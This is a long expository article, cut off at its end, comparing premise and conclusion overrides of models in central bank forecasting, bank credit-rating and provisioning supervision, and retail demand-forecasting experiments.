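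The Czech central bank limits how much it imposes on its model from outside. It fixes inflation and the exchange rate for only the first quarter of the forecast, so that the model can calculate how these variables and the interest rate should respond to one another afterwards. It fixes the whole path for government-set prices and conditions abroad. Czech interest rates can hardly influence these, so little feedback is lost.

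The ECB routinely uses inversion, which means imposing a result and solving for its causes. Each forecast for the five largest euro-area economies begins with the final version of the previous one. Staff add the latest data and extend them with the growth rates from the old forecast. They then fix the model's usual outputs at these values, and the software calculates the residuals that reproduce them. Next, they load the new conditioning assumptions and run the model forwards. The result, called "iteration zero", includes no manual adjustments and is the benchmark for the judgement that country experts add afterwards.

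The ECB also typically inverts the model on the national central banks' inflation forecasts for up to the next four quarters. The experts consult short-term estimates of GDP but may depart from them, for instance because the tools that produced them have made systematic errors.

### Why judgement becomes "other"

Many central banks cannot say exactly how much of a forecast is judgement. In the survey by Angelini and colleagues, 11 institutions, including the ECB, regularly report some form of judgement to the people who use their forecasts. About five more do so occasionally or only for selected variables. Once final data are available, the central banks of France and Italy also assess how much judgement contributed to their forecast errors.

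Most of the reporting works by subtraction. A central bank takes the total revision since its last forecast, subtracts the effects of new data and new assumptions, and treats what remains as judgement:

leftover = total revision − effect of new data − effect of new assumptions

Eighteen of the institutions can produce this kind of breakdown, and 13 report it regularly. They often label the leftover "other" because it may contain more than judgement. It also includes the effect of any changes staff have made to the model's structure since the last round. Slovenia's central bank calls the leftover "model-implied judgement" and accepts that it has no clear interpretation by itself, although its size can draw attention to gaps in the story behind the forecast.

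Judgement is hard to measure because doing so requires a forecast made without any, and no institution in the survey runs a purely model-based forecast as its normal process. What counts as judgement also depends on the main model. Suppose a specialised model of bank lending predicts weaker investment, and the staff adjust the main model to match. The ECB counts this as expert judgement, even though the prediction came from a model. A central bank whose main model already covered lending would report the same prediction as a model result.

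The survey report includes an example from Finland's central bank that breaks down a forecast revision by source. Between June and September 2024, the bank lowered its forecast of GDP growth in 2025 from 1.2% to 1.1%. New data added 0.1 percentage points, the new short-term outlook subtracted 0.2, and the contributions of external assumptions and judgement were both zero to one decimal place. Judgement's contribution was zero for every year in the table.

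The table explains a revision, so it shows only how much judgement changed. The September forecast still contained any judgement that the forecasters had added in June or earlier. To measure all the judgement in its main forecast, the Finnish bank also runs its model on the current external assumptions with no judgement and compares the two results. The ECB's iteration zero has the same limitation as the Finnish table, because its residuals come from inverting the model on the previous forecast and so include the judgement in that forecast.

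Angelini and colleagues therefore recommend a common procedure for setting "neutral" residuals, which follow from the model and contain no judgement from earlier rounds. They also want central banks to report judgement separately from other changes. A hospital could avoid some of this difficulty by saving the system's original recommendation before anyone edits it. But if next week's run starts from this week's edited plan, the recommendation saved next week will already contain this week's edits.

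### Bernanke's criticisms

The Bank of England had a severe form of this problem when it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) draws on about 60 interviews and three weeks at the Bank during a forecasting round. Bernanke accepted that judgement must remain central to forecasting, since people know things that models leave out, but he criticised what happens to judgements after people make them.

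At the time of the review, each forecast started from the last one, and the staff typically added new judgements to the old. The Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set interest rates, added its own. For example, its members had come to believe that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the models implied, so they changed the forecasts of both. The official central model, COMPASS, had lost much of its role, and the staff no longer used it to predict the effects of interest rates. One of its main remaining functions was to combine other models' results with human judgement and keep the accounts consistent.

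Bernanke warned that a persistent need for adjustments may indicate a faulty model, or a mistaken view of the economy that staff and policymakers share. If the staff correct the wage forecast by hand every quarter, the published figures may look sensible while the wage equation stays wrong, and nobody sees the bad forecast that would have prompted a repair. This criticism applies even to add factors, which keep the forecast internally consistent by letting the rest of the model recompute, but don't explain why the equation needed correcting.

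The review's remedy is to test old judgements regularly. Staff could rerun a forecast without a particular judgement and see how much the result changes. They could also rerun an old forecast with the oil prices and interest rates that later occurred. Any remaining error would then have to come from the model, the judgements or other unexpected events. But the Bank's software made these tests laborious, because staff had to move results between models by hand and entering judgements was complicated.

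Bernanke's other main criticism was of premises that the committee did not choose. The Bank's forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets and that fiscal policy would follow the government's latest official statements. This spared the committee from taking a public position on sensitive matters. If the Bank forecast a policy before ministers announced it, it could appear to pre-empt the government, and who should choose budget assumptions is itself a political question. But because of these assumptions, the Bank sometimes had to publish forecasts that its committee probably did not believe.

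In February 2021, the Bank's forecast assumed that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic, would end on schedule, and it showed high unemployment. Most people expected the government to extend the scheme, and it soon did. In August 2022, the forecast assumed that the government would not help households with energy bills, although most people expected it to, and showed high inflation and a long recession. In November 2022, the market path for interest rates was probably higher than the committee expected, and the Bank again forecast a long recession. The Governor told reporters that with a constant interest rate "the depth of the recession is much shallower".

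The committee could have used its judgement to move such a forecast closer to what it expected. Bernanke called this the least attractive of four options because it would mislead financial markets. Suppose markets expect an interest rate of 5%, and the committee expects to set 4%. A forecast that assumes 5% might show inflation falling to 1%, below the Bank's 2% target. An informed reader would infer that the committee thinks 5% is too high. If the committee instead raises its forecast of demand until inflation comes out at 2%, the published forecast will show inflation on target with a 5% interest rate, and the same reader will conclude that the committee approves of 5%.

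The adjustment to demand would carry through to inflation and unemployment, so the forecast's results would be consistent with one another but not with the interest rate published beside them. The hospital would have a similar problem if a rule barred the overseer from changing the official admissions forecast and she raised both nurses and beds by 10% instead. Kitchen staff, who rely on the official forecast, would read the plan as confirmation that 200 patients need 44 nurses and 264 beds.

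Bernanke's other three options leave the disputed premise visible or change it openly. The Bank could publish alternative scenarios beside the main forecast, warn more forcefully when it disagrees with an assumption, or make more use of its limited freedom to change the assumptions. It had occasionally used that freedom, as in November 2022, when the committee adopted a "working assumption" about help with energy bills after the Chancellor had said that some help would continue but not what form it would take. Central banks in Norway, Sweden and New Zealand go further and publish forecasts based on their own predictions of interest rates. The review left that larger change for the Bank to consider later, partly because the committee might not always want to guide markets so strongly.

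Some of the people Bernanke interviewed wondered whether the committee used the forecast to justify its interest-rate decision as much as to inform it. If so, some judgements would be implied premises, chosen because they lead to a result the committee already wants.

### Does judgement make forecasts more accurate?

Stephen McNees compared forecasts that American modellers had adjusted with the unadjusted output of their models. He reported in 1990 that the adjustments helped more often than they hurt, although the modellers tended to adjust too much. In 2011, Philip Hans Franses and colleagues found that experts at the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau improved on its model's forecasts, particularly over short horizons, and removed some of the model's bias.

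The most recent evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which the Bank produced partly in response to Bernanke. It compares the Bank's forecasts from February 2015 to August 2025 with those from two statistical models, a survey of outside forecasters and a mechanical run of COMPASS. The mechanical run used comparable conditioning assumptions but none of the Bank's other judgements, so comparing it with the Bank's forecasts comes close to isolating what staff and committee members added to their own model.

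The next table gives the typical error of the mechanical run divided by that of the published forecast, so a figure above 1 means the published forecast was more accurate. Typical error here is the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
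| GDP growth | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Judgement greatly improved forecasts of current inflation and GDP, for which the staff could use fresh monthly data and surveys that the mechanical run lacked. It also helped with GDP and wages a year ahead. Two and three years ahead, the published forecasts did no better than the model for GDP and slightly worse for inflation. The Bank concludes that none of the alternatives would have outperformed its forecasts over the decade. That is fair for all the variables and horizons taken together, but it doesn't mean that judgement improved every forecast.

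The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters of 2021, because the mechanical run used a version of COMPASS that they did not have. The Bank adopted that version only in February 2025, after drawing on recent experience to improve its treatment of energy. The mechanical run also had some human help, because beyond the current quarter it started from the staff's own short-term expectations.

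A simple statistical model that used only past unemployment forecast unemployment better than the Bank did up to a year ahead. Changes to the end date of the furlough scheme explain part of this, because the Bank's forecasts had to assume the official date. But the Bank has also overpredicted unemployment on average since 2015, and an internal evaluation that year had already found the same tendency. Given Bernanke's warning about unexamined judgements and models, we would expect errors to persist like this.

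The Bank of England also investigated its worst forecast error. In August 2021 it forecast that inflation would peak at 4% and then decline. In the last quarter of 2022, inflation was 8.2 percentage points above the forecast. Staff reran the old forecast with actual energy prices in place of the assumed ones and found that energy accounted for about 4 points, or half of the error. The assumed gas price had been 77% below the price the market reached in the third quarter of 2022.

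This is a premise override after the event, and it was possible because the gas price was an explicit input with a recorded value. The Bank could do the same for interest rates, which markets had expected to rise by 0.45 percentage points but which rose by 5.15. Higher rates reduced the error by holding inflation down. The prices of imported goods explain most of the rest, but this estimate depends more on staff judgement. Using its standard models, the Bank attributes nearly 1 point to these prices, and staff estimate that they added another 2 because companies passed on their costs faster and more fully than usual.

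The errors after 2022 were harder to trace. Inflation stayed high for longer than the Bank had predicted, and wrong conditioning assumptions, such as those for energy prices and interest rates, explain little of the average error two years ahead. The Bank thinks second-round effects, in which higher prices lead to higher wages and then to higher prices again, were probably an important cause. The committee had suspected this and used judgement to raise its inflation forecasts. According to the evaluation, these adjustments reduced the errors on average but were too small. Forecasts made two years ahead were still nearly 2 percentage points too low for inflation and nearly 3 too low for wage growth.

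Those adjustments support both sides of the argument about judgement. They made the forecasts better, but the Bank needed them because its models did not adequately capture how wages and prices were affecting each other. Staff have since used a separate model of wages and prices, which Bernanke developed with Olivier Blanchard, to check the size of the committee's adjustments. The Bank has also made it a priority to model the labour market better.

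## What have bank supervisors learned from tracking both kinds of override?

Supervisors expect commercial banks to keep better records of their judgements than many central banks keep. Under EU law, a bank that uses its own models to grade borrowers must document each override of a model's inputs or results and track how the affected loans perform.

A credit rating model takes facts about a borrower, such as a company's debts and earnings, and assigns a grade. Each grade has a probability of default, which is the chance that a borrower with that grade will default within a year. Banks use these probabilities to calculate how much capital they need to absorb unexpected losses, so a better grade usually lets a bank hold less capital. Provisions cover the losses that a bank expects, and they reduce its profits. A simple version of the calculation is

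expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × amount owed

where loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank would fail to recover.

### Recording overrides of credit ratings

The main rule is Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), which covers overrides of a rating process's inputs (premises) and outputs (conclusions). A bank must set out when staff may override either and who approves it, document each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the affected loans perform, including by person responsible. The bank should therefore notice if the borrowers that one manager upgrades default unusually often. Under Article 173, someone who does not directly benefit from the lending must complete or approve the ratings of companies, banks and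 governments.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from around the world, sets a similar standard in its *IRB approach*. The standard requires banks to monitor cases in which staff overrode a model's rating, excluded a variable or altered an input, and to track the performance of those cases separately.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, explains how to apply Article 172(3) in section 8.2 of its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). For each override, a bank should record its size, the reason, the date, and who made and approved it. Where possible, staff should choose the reason from a predefined list. Staff may make a borrower look riskier by any amount, but the bank must limit how much safer they can make one look. The limit applies to inputs as well as grades, because otherwise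 an analyst who was not allowed to raise a company's grade by two steps could get the same result by reducing the debts recorded in the model.

Each bank also sets a maximum override rate for each model and has to act when staff exceed it. If overrides are frequent, the bank should improve the model. *Input and Output Overrides*, from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, is stricter. It requires banks to recalibrate or replace any model whose inputs or outputs staff override often and by large amounts. Both rules treat frequent overrides as a sign of a faulty model, as Bernanke did. But a high rate could also mean that the model is fine and the analysts interfere too much.

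To tell these apart, a bank needs to know whether the overrides improved the ratings. The EBA asks banks to compare a model's performance before and after output overrides, and to take corrective action if the overrides made it much worse. It doesn't require this comparison for input overrides, although banks must still analyse how the affected loans perform. An output override leaves two grades to compare, the model's and the analyst's. After an input override, the bank can make the same comparison only if it kept the original input or the grade the model calculated from it.

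Output overrides need extra work for a different reason. Changing one output doesn't update the others. For a loan already in default, a bank estimates both the loss it expects and a more cautious figure that allows for a downturn. If someone overrides the expected loss for a reason that also applies to the cautious figure, the guidelines require a consistent override of that figure too. Similarly, the overseer in the hospital example would have to override the number of beds to match after typing in 44 nurses.

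### When a bank replaces its model

When a bank replaces its rating model, it has to decide what to do with years of old overrides. The overrides affect calibration, in which the bank sets each grade's probability of default to match the long-run default rate of the borrowers in it. Suppose a model puts 200 companies in grade 3, and 6 of them (3%) default. Analysts had moved 50 of the 200 to a worse grade, and those 50 included 4 of the 6 defaults. The 150 companies that stayed in grade 3 had a default rate of only 1.3%, so a bank that ignored the overrides would set the grade's probability of default at more than double what it should be.

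In question 2019_5029, a bank asked the EBA whether it could leave overrides out when it first calibrated a new model. It argued that its analysts could not realistically reassess every borrower as of every past date. Analysts had also made the old overrides in response to the old model's variables and weights. If they had downgraded companies facing lawsuits because the old model ignored lawsuits, applying those downgrades to a new model that included lawsuits would count the lawsuits twice.

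The bank preferred to wait until analysts had used the new model, then compare actual default rates with the estimated default probabilities before and after their overrides. If overrides cut the estimated probability for a group of borrowers from 4% to 1%, and 2% of them default, the analysts were right that the model was too pessimistic, but they overcorrected.

The EBA replied that calibration should generally take both kinds of override into account. If the new model still uses a variable that someone corrected, the bank should use the corrected value for that past case. For output overrides, it should rely on the grades that borrowers had at the time. If those grades are unavailable or no longer appropriate, for instance because the bank has changed its grading scale, the bank has to treat the gap as a deficiency, adjust for it as far as possible and add a margin of conservatism to its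 estimates, which it reviews every year.

Suppose a company's accounts show debts of €50 million, but an analyst knows it has since repaid €20 million. She can correct the debts to €30 million, after which the model moves the company from grade 4 to grade 3, or she can change the grade to 3 herself. Some years later, the bank replaces its seven-grade model with a twelve-grade one. If the new model still uses debts, the bank can enter €30 million and get a grade on the new scale. The old grade 3 may have no equivalent there, and even if it does, the bank can't tell from the old grade whether the analyst's objection would also apply to the new model.

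The correction stays useful for longer than the new grade because it is a claim about the company, while the grade is a judgement made in response to one model. Someone can therefore reuse an input override without knowing what the old model did with it. A good note could make an output override almost as reusable. If the analyst had written "€20 million repaid in March", the bank could work out the right debt figure years later. Standard reasons such as "information newer than the accounts" make overrides easier to count, but they would not give the bank enough detail to do this.

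Input overrides have two weaknesses here. If the new model doesn't use debts, the correction has no effect on the new grade. And if the analyst changed the debts only because she trusted the company's new managers and wanted it in grade 3, the new model would use the false figure, which could affect the grade more than she intended. The bank therefore needs her reason and the original figure. The Basel Committee requires banks to record the key data behind each rating, and the person or model responsible, in enough detail to regrade borrowers later.

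### Adjusting the total or the probability of default

Supervisors can use provisions to compare many banks at once. In November 2022 the ECB, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, asked 51 of them how they provided for "novel" risks such as energy shortages and geopolitical conflict. Banks had little historical data on these risks. The ECB repeated the exercise with 53 banks for its *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024). Both reviews distinguish overlays, which banks make after the model has run, from in-model adjustments.

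McCaul and Walter reported that in the third quarter of 2022 the banks' provisions for performing loans, meaning loans not in default, equalled 0.43% of the loans' value. Overlays accounted for 0.12 percentage points of that, or about 28%. The share at individual banks ranged from zero to well above 70%. At the end of 2023, overlays still made up roughly a quarter of the total. Depending on the risk, 53% to 76% of banks used overlays to account for it, and only 2% to 10% relied on in-model adjustments alone.

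Many of these overlays add an amount to the total expected loss. Others raise the probability of default, which is then used in the rest of the calculation. Supervisors also define these as overlays, but they affect the final provision in the same way as premise overrides.

The difference matters because IFRS 9 puts performing loans into two stages. Stage 1 loans need provisions for defaults expected over the next year. If a loan's risk has risen significantly since the bank made it, the loan moves to stage 2 and needs provisions for defaults expected over its whole remaining life. In an invented example, a bank has €100 million in loans to exporters, with four years left to run. The yearly probability of default is 2%, and the bank would lose 40% of the money lent to any exporter that defaulted. A trade war now threatens, and the bank wants to raise its provision by half. Under the bank's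 own rule, a loan moves to stage 2 when its probability of default rises by half.

| Adjustment | Probability of default | Stage | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 | €0.8 million |
| €0.4 million added to the total | 2% | 1 | €1.2 million |
| Probability raised, stage left alone | 3% | 1 | €1.2 million |
| Probability raised, stage reassessed | 3% | 2 | €4.6 million |

The last figure uses a four-year default probability of about 11.5% (1 − 0.97⁴) and ignores repayments and interest. If the bank adds €0.4 million to the total, it is treating the loans as much riskier while also holding that their risk has not risen enough to change their stage, which the ECB calls "a clear contradiction". By the second review, 49% of banks let their adjustments affect staging at least partly, up from 43% a year earlier.

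McCaul and Walter also found that the 31 banks that adjusted only the total had lower coverage (provisions as a share of loans) than the 8 that adjusted the probability of default, a statistically significant difference. The staging problem would produce a gap in this direction. But a bank with safer loans needs smaller provisions and may also see less reason to make detailed adjustments, so the adjustment method might not explain the whole gap.

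Their other correlation is weaker evidence. Among the 31 banks, those that relied more on overlays had lower coverage, but this could happen even if every bank made the same overlay. Suppose two banks each add an overlay of 0.1% of loans, but one bank's model produces provisions of 0.3% and the other's only 0.1%. The overlay is a quarter of total provisions at the first bank and half at the second, and the second has lower coverage because its model result is lower.

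### Why the ECB defends overlays

Despite these problems, the ECB concludes that overlays are the best solution for most banks facing novel risks. A statistical model estimates the effect of each risk from past defaults. If a risk has hardly any history, the estimate will be unreliable, and including the risk can also make the model worse at handling risks for which the bank has good data. Using an overlay for the new risk protects the rest of the model. Leaving the risk out altogether would be worse, according to the ECB, because the bank would then systematically underestimate its losses. IFRS 9 requires banks to consider all reasonable and supportable information, but it does not require them to put it through a model.

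A bank may know exactly which risk concerns it and still have no suitable input to change. This is a stronger reason for overriding conclusions than the head nurse's inability to name the faulty premise. Depending on the risk, 12% to 21% of banks relied mainly on older models that respond to the general economy, for example by changing the GDP forecast. That is a premise override, and the ECB considers it bad practice because a trade war can bankrupt exporters without reducing GDP.

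Suppose half of a bank's loans are to exporters and half are to companies that sell at home, all with a 2% probability of default. A trade war raises the exporters' probability to 6% and, by reducing foreign competition, lowers the others' to 1%. The average rises to 3.5%, but if the GDP forecast stays the same, the model still predicts 2%. Rerunning the model doesn't correct this because it has no input that distinguishes exporters from other borrowers.

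By 2024, the ECB's position had shifted slightly. In 2023, McCaul and Walter cited in-model adjustments based on scenarios and simulations as an example of best practice. In its 2024 report, the ECB recommends in-model solutions only where there is enough data. It still expects evidence for overlays, and it praises banks that enter higher interest costs into their clients' accounts and calculate how the clients' ratings would change. These banks change a premise, recompute the result outside their main model, and add it to that model's output. A bank can also move a whole group of exposed loans to stage 2, which removes the contradiction without requiring a forecast for each borrower.

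Many overlays do not meet this standard. The ECB found that a third of banks relied too heavily on purely subjective judgement, and 44% did not describe a clear division of responsibilities. Some banks used one "umbrella" overlay for many risks. Banco de España points out in its summary of the review that nobody can then assess whether the bank has covered each risk adequately. If the bank later releases half of the overlay, a reader cannot tell which risk has fallen.

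Supervisors have continued to find such problems. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) acknowledges progress but reports that "arbitrary overlays" persist, and the ECB (2026) lists banks' modelling of expected credit losses among the targets of its 2025 on-site inspections. Meanwhile, Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks 2026* (2026) found that overlays continued to shrink on average in banks' 2025 annual reports. The average does not show whether banks moved the risks into their models or decided that the risks had passed.

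### Overlays and profits

The 2024 review also compared provisions with profits before provisions at 51 banks, both measured relative to the size of their loan books. Banks with higher profits had larger overlays, and the relationship was statistically significant. The provisions calculated by the banks' models showed no such correlation.

The ECB sees this as a sign of earnings management, the use of accounting discretion to reach a desired profit figure. A bank that earns €100 million in a good year and €60 million in a bad one could report €60 million in both by adding a €40 million overlay in the good year. This complicates the EBA's policy for credit ratings, which sets no limit on cautious overrides. Excess caution about a borrower's grade mostly means the bank must hold more capital, but excess provisions can shift profit to a later year.

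The correlation fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The data are from a single date, the end of 2023, so they show that more profitable banks had larger overlays, but not that any bank raised its overlays when its profits rose. Something else could also have caused both the high profits and the large overlays. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, so a bank with many variable-rate loans would have earned more from them, and it would also have had an honest reason for a large overlay because its borrowers were under more strain.

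The lack of correlation for model results counts against some explanations of this kind. If profitable banks had made riskier loans, their models should have produced larger provisions too. But the models were poor at detecting novel risks, so those risks could still explain the pattern. Later losses would be a better test. If the overlays were honest forecasts, banks with larger overlays should later lose more on the same kinds of loan than their models had predicted.

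Other research avoids some of these difficulties by comparing banks that lend to the same company. Researchers at the ECB (2023) found that better-capitalised banks made considerably higher provisions than weaker banks for loans to the same firm in the same period, particularly after a default. Differences between borrowers cannot explain the gap, although differences in collateral might. The researchers consider the gap consistent with banks provisioning as much as they can afford. The finding concerns capital rather than profits, and total provisions rather than overlays, so it is evidence that discretion affects provisions but does not show where in the calculation banks use it.

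The 2024 comparison also doesn't establish that premise overrides are safer. It compares overlays with model results, which by the ECB's definitions include any in-model adjustments. Few banks relied on in-model adjustments alone, so the missing correlation may mean only that banks seldom changed their models' inputs, not that the inputs would be hard to use for the same purpose.

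## Does adjusting inputs give better decisions than adjusting outputs?

A bank can see how a loan turned out after an override, but not what would have happened without it. Retailers can come closer to a fair test because they forecast demand for thousands of products in hundreds of stores. They can follow their planners' changes in some cases, ignore them in others and compare the results. Most experiments relevant to choosing between the two kinds of override therefore concern demand forecasts.

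As with the hospital's admissions figure, editing a demand forecast overrides a conclusion if the forecast is the end product, and overrides a premise if software then uses it to calculate an order.

### Typing a number or flagging an event

*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) compared six ways of combining a planner's judgement with an algorithm's forecast. *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), a patent application that reproduces text from the study, defines all six. The table below applies them, with invented numbers, to the hospital overseer who expects an outbreak when the system forecasts 200 admissions.

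| Method | What the overseer enters | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Judgmental adjustment | A new forecast of 220 | Uses 220 |
| Quantitative correction | A forecast of 220 | Corrects it for the bias in her past forecasts |
| Forecast combination | Her own separate forecast of 220 | Averages it with 200 to get 210 |
| Judgement as a model input | 20 extra patients because of the outbreak | Adds 20 to its forecast |
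| Integrative judgment learning | A change of 20 | Scales the change by how her past changes turned out, perhaps to 12 |
| Human-guided learning | "Outbreak: yes" | Estimates the effect from earlier outbreaks |

The first method is the most common in practice. In survey figures the study cites, about 45% of respondents used it, 24% averaged the two forecasts and 15% used quantitative correction.

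Human-guided learning is the method that Brau and colleagues invented. In its simplest form, the software fits this equation to past data:

forecast = β₀ + β₁ × algorithm's forecast + β₂ × event

The event variable is 1 if the planner flags an event and 0 if she doesn't, so β₂ is the typical effect of a flagged event. The planner never has to say how large the effect will be. The method can also use ordinary adjustments by discarding the number the planner typed and keeping only the fact that she made a change.

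The argument for this division of labour is that people are good at noticing events but poor at judging how much to trust their own estimates. A 10% chance of 100 extra sales should raise a forecast by 10 units, the same as a certain gain of 10 sales. Brau and colleagues expected people to focus on the 100 and give too little weight to the 10%. An algorithm with a record of similar events can estimate both the size of the effect and its probability.

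In the laboratory, participants forecast a demand series that started at about 100 units and rose by 5 each period, with random noise of at most 3 units either way. In some periods demand also jumped by 35 to 47 units, and participants had information about these jumps that the algorithm lacked. The field study coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic and used data from a retailer that already had a sophisticated machine-learning system. It covered more than 3 million events, according to a summary by Walton College, the business school where Aloysius works.

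Human-guided learning was more accurate than the first four methods in the table. It performed about as well as integrative judgment learning, and better in some circumstances.

It also beat using judgement as a model input, although that method too takes in the planner's knowledge before the final forecast. So the advantage can't come simply from making the adjustment earlier. It depends at least partly on whether the planner or the software estimates the size of the effect, and both leading methods leave some or all of that estimate to the software.

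The laboratory task also suited an algorithm that learns from past events, because the jumps were so similar in size. A program that added 41 units every time would have missed the true jump by only 3.4 units on average. Hospital outbreaks vary much more. For the first outbreak of a new disease, the software would also have no earlier cases from which to estimate β₂.

### Asking people only for what the algorithm lacks

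A company can also improve its forecasts by changing the question it asks its planners. Companies usually ask planners for their forecast. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) proposed asking instead how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for information only the person has. They call the answer a private information adjustment.

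Some simple algebra shows why the second question can work better. Let A be the algorithm's forecast, and suppose that it makes perfect use of the data available to it. Let Z be the effect of what only the overseer knows, so that actual admissions are A + Z. People make random errors when they combine information. Call her error on the shared data e and her error on her private information u. Then

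direct forecast = A + Z + e + u

private information adjustment = Z + u

If the hospital asks her for a direct forecast, the software can subtract A, but that leaves Z + e + u. The error e remains, even though the software didn't need her opinion on the shared data.

Suppose Z, e and u vary independently of one another from week to week, with means of zero and standard deviations of 10, 10 and 5 patients respectively. The software can add her answer in full or give it the weight that minimises the error.

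| What the hospital uses | Typical error, answer used in full | Typical error, answer weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Direct forecast | 11.2 | 7.5 |
| Private information adjustment | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Used in full, her direct forecast is worse than no human input at all, although she knows something important. With the best weights, and writing V for a variance (the square of a standard deviation), the second question reduces the squared error by a further

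V(Z)² × V(e) ÷ [(V(Z) + V(u)) × (V(Z) + V(u) + V(e))]

When V(e) is zero, meaning the person handles the shared data with perfect consistency, the gap is zero and the choice of question doesn't matter. The gap widens as V(e) grows and narrows as V(u) grows. Ibrahim and colleagues proved these results in their models, and their experiments with students and online workers supported them.

The method requires people to know what the algorithm already uses. The NHS forecasting tool takes in temperature forecasts, so an overseer who adds 15 patients for a cold snap would probably count the cold twice.

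A private information adjustment of 20 works like an add factor of 20 on the admissions equation. It is more accurate than a direct forecast because the forecaster adjusts only for the outbreak. A premise override tends to narrow her adjustment in the same way, because she has to pick the premise she disagrees with.

### Splitting the difference with the algorithm

People who see an algorithm's forecast and may depart from it often use their private information badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit that they call naïve advice-weighting:

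final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

The habit is naïve because the weight w stays the same whether or not the person knows anything extra. Suppose an overseer always gives her own estimate half the weight. In the outbreak week, she privately expects 220 admissions, the algorithm forecasts 200, and she settles on 210, which is 10 too few if she is right about the outbreak. In an ordinary week, she has a vague feeling that 190 is closer and settles on 195, which is 5 too few if the algorithm's forecast of 200 was right. She should have used all her information in the first week and ignored her feeling in the second.

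Balakrishnan and colleagues showed online participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's using a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used, but not its inner workings, cut the error by 25%. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, instead of averaging, cut the error by 34%.

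Forecast combination, which nearly a quarter of the surveyed respondents used, makes the same fixed weight part of company procedure. It also leaves a misleading record. If the admissions field shows 210, a later reader would infer that somebody expected 10 extra patients, when the overseer expected 20 and the algorithm expected none.

### Two field experiments with spare parts

The experiments so far score forecasts by their accuracy. Two others measured profit, both at companies that sell spare parts.

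Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) studied a car-parts retailer with an AI tool that flagged poorly selling products for removal from its stores. The retailer's buyers, or merchants, rejected more than half of the recommendations and kept the products. The retailer followed these overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The 12-month trial covered more than 30,000 products and found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

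However, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market. A new part has no sales history for the tool to use, but merchants can ask the supplier, who already sells the part to dealerships for repairs under warranty. The overall result was negative because most of the parts were mature or in decline.

In the later experiment, merchants changed a forecast that an inventory algorithm then used. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that this raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. According to a web appendix, the data covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, who changed the forecasts for about four in five of the established products.

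The loss of nearly 6% from adjusting outputs and the gain of nearly 5% from adjusting inputs come from separate experiments. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of override, so these results don't establish that moving judgement from outputs to inputs would turn the loss into a gain.

| | Kesavan and Kushwaha | Kesavan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants changed | The decision to remove a product | The demand forecast behind the stock decision |
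| Direction of the change | Only towards keeping the product | Up or down |
| What the researchers compared | Stores that followed the overrides with stores that ignored them | Products open to merchants' changes with fully automated products |
| Average effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |

The second row alone could explain much of the difference. If merchants are generally too reluctant to drop products, giving them a power they can use only to keep products will lose money. In the later experiment, the upward and downward changes nearly cancelled out.

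Editing an input might work better for a yes-or-no decision because it shows whether new information is enough to change the decision. Suppose the tool drops any part with expected sales of fewer than 2 a year, and it expects a certain part to sell 0.5. A merchant knows of a garage that will probably buy one more. If she enters that, the forecast rises to 1.5 and the tool still drops the part. If she vetoes the removal, the store keeps the part, and she can't tell from the veto that her information, though correct and relevant, wasn't enough to change the decision. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

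In both experiments, merchants helped most with new products. In the later one, their changes cut the average squared forecast error, adjusted for the number of stores, from 5.98 to 2.35 for new products, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established ones. So the gains were largest where the merchants were most likely to know something the algorithm didn't.

Kesavan and colleagues also work out how good an adjustment has to be. Let ε be the algorithm's error (forecast minus actual demand) and η the merchant's change. The change alters the variance of the error by

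var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The first term is always positive because any change adds some variation. Adjustments therefore help only if they offset enough of the algorithm's errors to outweigh that variation. In the simplest case, a single forecast improves only if the change is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the error. If the hospital's forecast is 10 patients too low, adding 15 improves it, but adding 25 makes it worse. In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130, so they helped overall. But a merchant with real private information can make a forecast worse by overreacting to it.

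More accurate forecasts didn't always mean more profit. The merchants' changes raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although accuracy gains did not differ measurably between the two groups. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the previous year's gross margin, the top fifth accounted for 97% of the total profit gain. For products in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, the changes reduced profit. The merchants may have taken more care with the products that earned the most.

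### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

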